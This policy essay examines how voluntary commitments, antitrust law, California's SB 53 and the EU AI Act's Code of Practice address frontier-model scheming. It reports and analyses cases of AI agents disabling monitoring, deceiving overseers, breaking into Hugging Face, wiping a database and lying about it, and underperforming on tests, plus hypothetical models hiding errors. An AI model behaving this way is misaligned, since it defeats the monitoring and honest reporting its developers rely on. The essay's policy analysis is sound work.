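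The companies nevertheless continued to discuss limits. On 19 October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits. His call does not yet commit anyone to anything that could be checked or breached. But senior figures at two of the strongest competitors were now publicly asking for much the same thing, which makes it harder to blame the lack of an agreement on their unwillingness to talk.

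### The antitrust problem

Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. They are challenging because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat the worst agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

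Antitrust officials might object to an agreement to pause because it could look like an agreement to restrict output, which is a classic antitrust offence. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 per cent less per unit of text than the model before it. If OpenAI and its rivals had agreed to hold back their new models for three months, a customer spending a million dollars a month on the older model would have paid up to 600,000 dollars more over that time and used a weaker model. For the customer, the effect would have been the same as a cartel's. The companies might have excellent safety reasons for the delay, but a cartel could claim to have the same reasons.

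A company that pauses on its own does not break the Sherman Act, because it has made no agreement with a competitor. But pausing alone also harms a company most, and the legality of a joint pause, which would harm it least, is in doubt. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is probably lawful too, because the company adopted it alone. If several rivals published matching promises after talking to one another, a court might see an agreement. Felstead finds a similar problem in OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The other project would have to accept the help, which would create an agreement.

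Other kinds of cooperation are less risky. Companies can test each other's models and share incident reports and methods for detecting deception without reducing what they sell. Felstead thinks courts would uphold many such arrangements, but that uncertainty alone can deter a cautious company. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. If so, that fear matters a great deal for scheming, because all the models and training runs in OpenAI's September reports were unreleased.

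The White House accord doesn't remove the uncertainty. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord is not a law and cannot exempt them from one. Felstead describes four possible remedies:

- **Amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** This law already guarantees joint research a hearing under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. It excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could allow such restrictions when a specific danger triggers them, as long as they are temporary and open to review.
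- **A new exemption for sharing information.** A 2015 law lets companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without breaching antitrust law. Congress could extend this to the dangers of frontier models.
- **New official guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They could issue a new version that covers safety research, which would not require Congress to act.
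- **Advance review.** Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan before they carry it out.

An exemption for sharing information would help researchers compare how different models hide what they do, but it would not protect a joint pause. Only the first remedy deals directly with joint pauses. It is also the easiest to abuse, because large companies could agree to "pause" whenever a price war threatened. Requiring a specific trigger should prevent this for hacking, where a test can show what a model can do. It would work less well for scheming, because nobody has a reliable test for it and companies could argue indefinitely over whether the trigger had been met.

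### How much voluntary limits can do

The best argument for voluntary limits is that companies can act on them quickly. Anthropic offered access to embedded evaluators in September and had them at work by the end of November, while Amodei points out that passing laws can take time. Developers also know more than legislators about how their models fail, and they can correct a bad rule quickly. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some of its tests didn't use basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed others to provide the safety margin its policy called for. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk.

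After missing a deadline for its tests, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. Rushed tests are a real problem, and outside evaluators have complained about them. But the extension also made Anthropic's own rule easier to follow. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether the company fixed a flawed rule or weakened its commitment without knowing how much the extra time improved the tests.

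Amodei's broader defence is what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Altman's promise to match the embedded evaluators is a good example of a practice spreading, as he made it the same day Anthropic made its own. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which draws others into that race, and that its "top" is still far too low. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits and customers can see, and a company can advertise its evaluators more easily than the quality of its search for hidden aims.

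Critics' other main complaint is that the companies judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy (the responsible scaling officer) normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Its leaders or the Trust decide whether both conditions apply, although the Trust can also request a review at any time. A separate outside review checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

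The roadmap works in a similar way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic set the goal, compared the results and declared success itself. The success may well be genuine, since the comparison was specific and the company had set a date in advance. A goal of "no serious scheming" would be much harder to grade, and a company could declare success simply because it had not found any.

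Anthropic's policy treats deception as a serious problem, but it addresses the problem through recommendations for the industry. For AI systems with access to sensitive assets, it recommends "evidence that AI models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". It also warns that AI systems may manipulate the evidence for a safety assessment once they do much of the research behind it. Anthropic expects to meet the first recommendation itself but does not guarantee that it will, because models may become able to detect and manipulate tests.

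If Anthropic breaks its policy, employees can report it anonymously, and the company has promised to investigate and not to retaliate. It tells its board about serious cases and "may" tell the public. There is no fine, and the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. In the worked example, a developer that skips testing gains 8. A voluntary rule changes its decision only if the damage to its reputation, or the loss of staff who believed in the rule, would outweigh that gain. The damage might be large for a company whose employees joined because of its promises, but it would be small if the breach was a cursory test that nobody outside the company heard about.

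Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race. He told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei's November essay goes some way towards this by proposing legislation with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a law would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would not need an agreement with one another to slow down.

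## California's SB 53 and required disclosure

California was the first American state to pass a law specifically about the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Under the law, each company still decides how to search for dangerous behaviour, but it must publish its approach, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state.

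SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). SB 53 instead follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

### Who the law covers and what it requires

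The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

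| What the company must provide | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework (large developers only) | The public | Review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| A transparency report on a new or substantially changed model | The public | No later than the model's release |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers only) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
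| A report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| A warning, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

Most of this concerns catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

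The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, among them the risk that a model evades oversight. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring companies to look for scheming, and they only have to describe their approach. A California State Assembly committee wrote that an earlier draft set no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risk.

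SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A company that promises monthly tests for deception breaks the law if it skips one, but a promise to test "where appropriate" is hard to break. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

In their transparency reports, large developers must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must publish these summaries only when they release a model to others, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report. The state does receive summaries of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, but a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise.

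A large developer that breaks these rules, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. OpenAI takes in a million dollars about every 13 minutes, based on the lower of the two estimates of its revenue, 40 billion dollars a year. In the earlier rough calculation, a three-week delay for testing cost a developer 5.8 million dollars in lost sales. If the state caught every violation, a developer would have to commit six, each carrying the full penalty, before the expected fines outweighed that loss. It would have to commit 58 if the state caught one in ten.

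The law also protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

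Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give monthly updates to the person who used it and quarterly updates to its officers and directors. An engineer outside this group who notices a model editing its logs has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection does not cover disclosures to journalists, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic staff made in November.

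### When deception counts as an incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury caused by tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury caused by the developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is deception by the model, which counts even if nobody is hurt and matters most for scheming. CalMatters omits it when describing the incidents companies must report.

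The model must use "deceptive techniques", which the act does not define. Open disobedience or an unintentional error would not qualify. The techniques must also serve "to subvert" something, which suggests a purpose, so a company could argue that a false log entry was only a hallucination. The company makes the first judgement and holds nearly all the evidence.

The clause covers only deception directed at the developer. It would not cover a case like the Replit agent that wiped a database and lied about it, because that agent deceived a customer. It also would not cover the OpenAI model that uploaded a source itself and then cited it to a user. A model that misleads customers may well mislead its developer too, but the clause does not require the company to report anything until it does.

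The aim must be to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". Limits on internet access and monitors that read an agent's chain of thought clearly count. It is less clear whether ordinary code review does. Its main purpose is to catch bugs, but it may also be the only time a person sees what an agent has written.

The act excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exclusion, each time a model got questions wrong on purpose in Apollo's maths test might have counted as an incident, and developers would have had a good reason to stop running such tests. The exclusion covers only tests meant to bring out deception. OpenAI's tests in July measured hacking ability, so if an agent had deceived the company's monitors during one of them, the exclusion should not have applied.

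The exclusion applies even when a test is so realistic that the model mistakes it for real work and deceives the testers. Such deception would be better evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use than most tests can provide.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is probably the hardest condition to apply because the act does not specify a baseline for the increase. If the baseline is the company's previous assessment, a company that already expected its model to deceive could say that the risk had not increased, while one that had assumed the model was honest would have to report the same behaviour.

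The link to a catastrophe is also open to interpretation. On a narrow reading, a lie counts only if it makes 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage noticeably more likely. On a broad reading, a model that fools its monitors has already begun to evade its developer's control, which is one of the three routes to catastrophe in the definition. The broad reading would cover many cases of scheming. The narrow one would cover very few, so a company that would rather not report has a reason to prefer it.

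Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, and no reported loss came near a billion dollars. The deception clause also fits poorly, because the agents mostly got around technical barriers and were often frank in their reasoning. But an unsupervised cyberattack is the kind of conduct that the law's definition of catastrophic risk describes, so the break-in may have missed the threshold more because it involved too little deception than because it wasn't dangerous enough.

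### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a company uses a model to maintain its software. The model mistakenly switches off part of the system that records what other AI agents do, notices the mistake, and edits the record so that the system appears to be working. This could happen in a test, where testers planted the fault to see whether the model would admit it, or during real work inside the company.

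| Condition | Staged test | Real internal work |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses a deceptive technique | Yes | Yes |
| The developer is the one deceived | Yes | Yes |
| The aim is to subvert controls or monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| It happens outside a test designed to elicit it | No | Yes |
| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Makes no difference | Depends on what the records protected |
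| The company must report it as an incident | No | Perhaps |

In the staged case, the company would have no incident to report even if the model hid its error in 400 runs out of 1,000. But if the test was part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, a large developer would have to include the result in the summary it publishes at release or in the confidential summary about internal use that it sends to the state. The company also could not publicly claim that its tests for catastrophic risk had found no deception.

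In the real case, the answer depends on the last condition. If the missing records covered agents that could copy the company's most capable model or change its security settings, the model has removed the means of noticing a disaster, and the company should report it. If they covered an agent that books meeting rooms, the company almost certainly doesn't have to. Had the model hidden errors in a sales forecast instead, the case would probably fail an earlier condition, because a forecast is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

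A developer may therefore have to report a single ambiguous episode but not a carefully measured 40 per cent rate. That is reasonable for a register of incidents, but the state would learn more about the model from the rate.

Something like the second case may already have happened. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If they did so by deceiving the company, that would meet most of the conditions. Any report OpenAI made to the state would be confidential.

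The 15-day deadline also has a weakness, because it runs from the day the company discovers the critical safety incident. A company that spends a month working out whether its model edited the record deliberately can argue that it discovered an incident only at the end of that month.

### How disclosure is meant to change incentives

Customers could be the first to benefit from disclosure. They can pay more for a tested model only if they can tell which models have been tested, and a transparency report gives them some evidence. But each company chooses its own tests and writes its own summary, so differences between two reports may reflect the companies' writing more than their models.

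Investors can use the same documents to judge whether a company is taking risks that could cost them money. Publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, already have to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as CNA explains. SB 53 gives investors a framework to compare with the company's conduct, but not the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law.

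Staff can hold their employer to a published framework. A researcher who knows that the company promised a particular test and never ran it can point to a breach of the law rather than a disagreement with a manager. Staff may be the framework's most important audience, since customers and investors will rarely know which tests a company skipped.

If a company's disclosure documents describe its monitoring as thorough, a court can compare that claim with the company's records. A misleading claim can also matter outside SB 53, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their products.

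Lawmakers are the remaining audience for SB 53's disclosures. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and Brookings explains the law in similar terms. Confidential incident reports can still serve this purpose, because the state can pass them to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government.

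SB 53's most lasting effect might be that the reports it requires lead to new rules, but that would take time. A company deciding this month whether to delay a release will give little weight to a rule that its report might inspire two years later. A company that does think that far ahead may prefer to show lawmakers less.

### The reward for not looking

The main objection to SB 53 is that requiring a company to report what it finds discourages it from looking. Suppose a thorough search of a developer's internal logs has a 5 per cent chance of turning up a reportable incident, and reporting one would cost the developer 40 units in investigations, retraining and bad publicity. The duty to report then adds 2 units to the expected cost of searching, which a developer can avoid by not searching, since it would then have nothing to report.

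Larger fines for concealment can strengthen a company's incentive not to look for incidents. Suppose the fine is 100, the state catches one concealed incident in ten, and reporting an incident costs the company 40. Hiding an incident then costs 10 on average, so a cynical company hides it. If the state raises the fine to 1,000, hiding costs 100 on average and the company reports. But finding an incident now costs the company 40 instead of 10, so it has more reason not to search.

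SB 53 avoids part of this problem by excluding staged tests, which a developer can run without creating a reportable incident. The objection applies mainly to searching the records of real work. A scheming model is least likely to think it is being tested during real work, so the law puts its extra burden on the more informative kind of search.

Events in 2026 give the objection some support. When California sued OpenAI in November, its complaint cited OpenAI's own October report on the agents that could disable monitoring and a later OpenAI paper on how capable models become harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A lawyer at a rival company could conclude that publishing less is safer. But the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for a lack of transparency, and the suit concerns a break-in that Hugging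 Face announced before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so publishing less would not have kept OpenAI out of court.

The most direct remedy is to require companies to test for scheming. California's experts now recommend independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A company could satisfy such a rule with a superficial test, and a model may recognise that it is being tested even when the test is good. Requiring companies to keep and read the records of AI agents working inside them would probably be more useful against scheming than another staged test.

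If keeping incident reports confidential cut the cost of reporting an incident from 40 to 10, the extra cost of searching would fall from 2 to 0.5. SB 53 already keeps the reports from the public, but this means customers and investors cannot respond to them. The company also cannot be sure that a report will stay with the emergency office, because the state may pass it to other agencies. The attorney general, who can sue the company, is one of the officials allowed to pass reports on.

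**Protection for early reporting.** Reporting promptly under SB 53 does not protect a company from later lawsuits. A law could reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, or stop claimants from using the report as evidence of negligence. This would work much like the lower charge for harm from a tested model in the worked example. The protection should depend on fixing the fault, or a company could get this protection just by filing a report.

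**Whistleblowers.** Although employees cannot report scheming that nobody has noticed, they can reveal a company's decision not to look for it, which will never appear in an incident report. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the July break-in knew of such a decision. Whether SB 53 would protect people like them depends on their jobs and on what they could show. Weak monitoring breaks the law only if the company's framework promised better. Otherwise, to be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the weak monitoring poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

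These measures would work better together. A duty to monitor would produce more findings, confidentiality and protection would make them less damaging to report, and whistleblowers could expose a company that only pretended to monitor. SB 53 has a version of the confidentiality and whistleblower measures but no duty to monitor, so a company can avoid most of the findings those measures are meant to reveal by not looking for them.

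### The first year

The leading developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, as the Legislature acknowledged in the act. Their frameworks are therefore weak evidence that the law changed how hard companies look for scheming. The law did make large developers liable for a penalty if they ignore their own frameworks.

Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies reported during the year. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary until 1 January 2027, and that summary will give only anonymous totals. A total of zero could mean that models behaved well, that companies read the deception clause narrowly, or that they did not look for incidents.

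The first publicly alleged breach concerned safeguards against scheming. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that risk level but that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

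OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the safeguards applied only in narrower circumstances. Whoever was right, the dispute shows how much a company gains from writing the rule it has to follow, since it can publish a clarification with the model and then argue that it complied all along.

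Enforcement after the Hugging Face break-in relied on older laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices, but no claim under SB 53.

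The suit nevertheless addresses some of the same problems as SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive because it was developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost it far more than a million dollars. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty, so the older laws would be more useful here even if the break-in had been reportable. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

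*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This prediction proved partly right in 2026, when a watchdog made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, and outside researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki. The public did not learn of any of these through a report under SB 53.

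### Proposals to strengthen the law

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but say California must strengthen the organisations and methods that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate its own development. They also leave open how detailed a framework should be, which matters a great deal if a vague one is safer for the company. Some of the people involved have since moved to organisations with a stake in these questions: one author now works at the state's emergency office, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

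Better evaluation would do the most to address scheming, because companies cannot report scheming that nobody has detected. Wider reporting would help with cases like the Hugging Face break-in. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to find ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and the recommendations they published on 18 November would expand it. If the Legislature adopts the wider reporting duty without the mandatory testing proposed alongside it, companies will have a stronger reason not to look for incidents, because they would have to report more of what they find.

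OpenAI also wants a stricter law. In August, a year after lobbying against SB 53, it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That would not by itself make the rules a bad idea. A company that has just paid for better monitoring has a sound commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too.

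Other states have followed California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois. It argues that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days.

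The shorter deadline is useful when an agent is still active on another organization's network and other companies need a warning. It helps less with suspected scheming, because three days may not be enough to establish whether a model deceived anyone. A company could send a preliminary report and correct it later, which California's law also allows. Neither deadline puts pressure on a company that has not looked for scheming.

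## The EU AI Act and required evaluations

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the risks they find, so developers cannot lawfully avoid bad findings by not testing. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later. How much the duties help against scheming depends on whether a scheming model can pass the tests. Developers also still make most of the decisions about what to test and what counts as safe.

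### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market, "that can be propagated at scale". According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide are affected. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that open-source models are not exempt and that a developer must notify the Commission while still developing such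 a model.

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, sale or use, and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for inadequate safety measures is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 40 billion dollars, the lower estimate for OpenAI, that would be 1.2 billion dollars, compared with 1 million dollars per violation under SB 53. If the Commission caught only one breach in 200 and imposed the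 maximum each time, the expected fine per breach would be 6 million dollars, slightly more than the 5.8 million dollars lost through a three-week delay in the earlier calculation. However, the Commission may rarely impose the maximum.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act gives little detail about how to test a model. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies much of this detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

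The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that matters for scheming. Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

### How the Code treats deception

Every signatory of the Code must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, misalignment and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible causes. A company therefore cannot leave scheming out of its assessment by arguing that its models have never schemed.

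The Code also lists tendencies, which it calls propensities, that can give rise to systemic risk. Several of them bear on scheming:

- misalignment with what people intend
- using capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive
- obscuring sources of information
- harmful resistance to having its goals changed
- seeking power
- colluding with other AI systems

A separate list of capabilities includes evading human oversight and detecting when a test is under way. Separating capabilities from tendencies is useful because a model may be able to deceive its developer without being inclined to.

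SB 53 leaves "deceptive techniques" undefined, but the Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. It gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The definition does not require proof of a hidden aim, which makes it easier to apply than Shi and colleagues' definition of strategic deception. However, a company could still argue that one false report was an isolated error and therefore not systematic.

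Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimise both the failure to bring out a model's full capabilities and deception by the model during testing. They have made more visible progress on the first. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the testing practices of eight developers with this requirement. It recorded practices such as flexible compute limits in hacking tests and several attempts at each task in weapons-related tests. Both help to measure abilities that a model does not hide, but they do little to reveal one that it consistently hides.

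Companies must also ensure that their tests fairly indicate how a model behaves outside the test, which the Code calls external validity. The Code suggests documenting how the test differs from real use. External validity is the hardest condition to meet for models that recognise when they are being tested, and the Code does not prescribe how to meet it.

### When outsiders must test a model

A signatory must have independent evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances and management, and they must have adequate time and access. Where appropriate, access includes the model's chain of thought, its activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far less than the Code suggests.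 This does not prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is an example and Apollo was not Astra's only outside tester.

A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it searches early and finds nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor improvements, and the company must know of no other reason to think it riskier. A model that underperforms on purpose could meet the condition about scores, so it might be exempted from outside testing even though it needs it most.

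### One model from first assessment to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing Heron, an imaginary agent for office work. The table shows how the Code's process would apply to Heron, using invented results.

| Stage | What happens | What the company judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Loss of control is on the list automatically. Staff describe how Heron might hide mistakes from its supervisors. | Which scenarios to consider, and in how much detail |
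| Test | Heron hides a mistake in 12 of 1,000 staged runs and mentions being tested in 300. An outside team finds similar rates. | Which tests to run, and which outsiders are qualified |
| Estimate the risk | The company rates loss of control as severe but unlikely. | How likely and how severe the harm is; it need not give a number |
| Compare with a limit | The company's limit is a model that can evade its monitors for a day. Heron manages an hour. | Where the limit lies, and how large a safety margin to add |
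| Reduce the risk | The company adds a second monitor and repeats the tests. | Whether the new monitor works well enough |
| Decide | The company releases Heron and sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Watch after release | A customer complains that Heron invented a record. | Whether the complaint undermines the case for release |

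The company exercises its own judgement at all seven stages. The outside team checks only the company's tests, and the AI Office usually sees the full assessment when Heron goes on sale. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. The Commission can restrict Heron after its release, but the Code does not require the company to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing it.

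The company must define its limits in terms of capabilities and may also consider tendencies. The 12 hidden mistakes show a tendency, so they need not count when the company compares Heron with its limit. If Heron could have evaded the monitors for a week but deliberately did so for only an hour, its result would still have been below the limit. The safety margin is supposed to allow for such errors, but the company decides its size.

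The report to the AI Office must contain all the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. If 12 of 1,000 runs contained a hidden mistake, five samples would have about a 6 per cent chance of including one of them. The company must also send any records that materially affect its understanding of the risk, but it chooses which records those are. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and would have good reason to if the reported rate looked low for a model that often mentions being tested.

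### When a scheming model passes

The main objection to requiring tests is that a pass may reassure people without making them safer. In the earlier example of a model that usually recognised the test, a pass lowered the estimated chance of scheming only from 10 to about 9.5 per cent. Suppose a scheming model would do serious damage 5 per cent of the time under close monitoring and 20 per cent without it. A developer that never ran the test but monitored the model closely would face a 0.5 per cent chance of serious damage. A developer that ran the test and stopped monitoring closely because the model passed would face a 1.9 per cent chance.

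A required test also gives companies a specific result to work toward. If a scheming model passes half the time, and its developer makes small changes and tries again after each failure, the model has a 94 per cent chance of passing within four attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the changes leave the scheming intact. The developer could sincerely believe each time that it had fixed the problem.

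Training a model against the test could be worse than repeating the test. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively whenever a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses examples meant to provoke the behaviour, taught the models to hide it better. Scheming that arises by accident might be easier to remove than deception that researchers planted deliberately. But a company testing a new model would not know what to look for, as these researchers did.

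Voluntary tests have these weaknesses too. Requiring a test still removes the disadvantage of being the only company to run it. In the worked example, each developer earns 4 more if both must test than if both skip the test. If models can hide scheming from the test, so that it only cuts the risk of harm from 3 to 2 per cent, each developer still gains 2, and each test reduces other people's expected loss by 50. Even a weak test is therefore worth requiring, unless passing it leads companies to drop precautions that did more good than the test.

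### Making a required test harder to fool

Requiring companies to report their doubts along with their results can limit false reassurance. Signatories must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case for release, and describe the limits of their safety measures. For example, the Code notes that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later cases harder to identify. It also lists a less readable chain of thought among the changes a company might report. Because companies must report all relevant results, the AI Office should also see if a model failed three times before passing. A company can report all of this and still decide that the risk is acceptable, but it would find it harder to claim later that nobody foresaw the problem.

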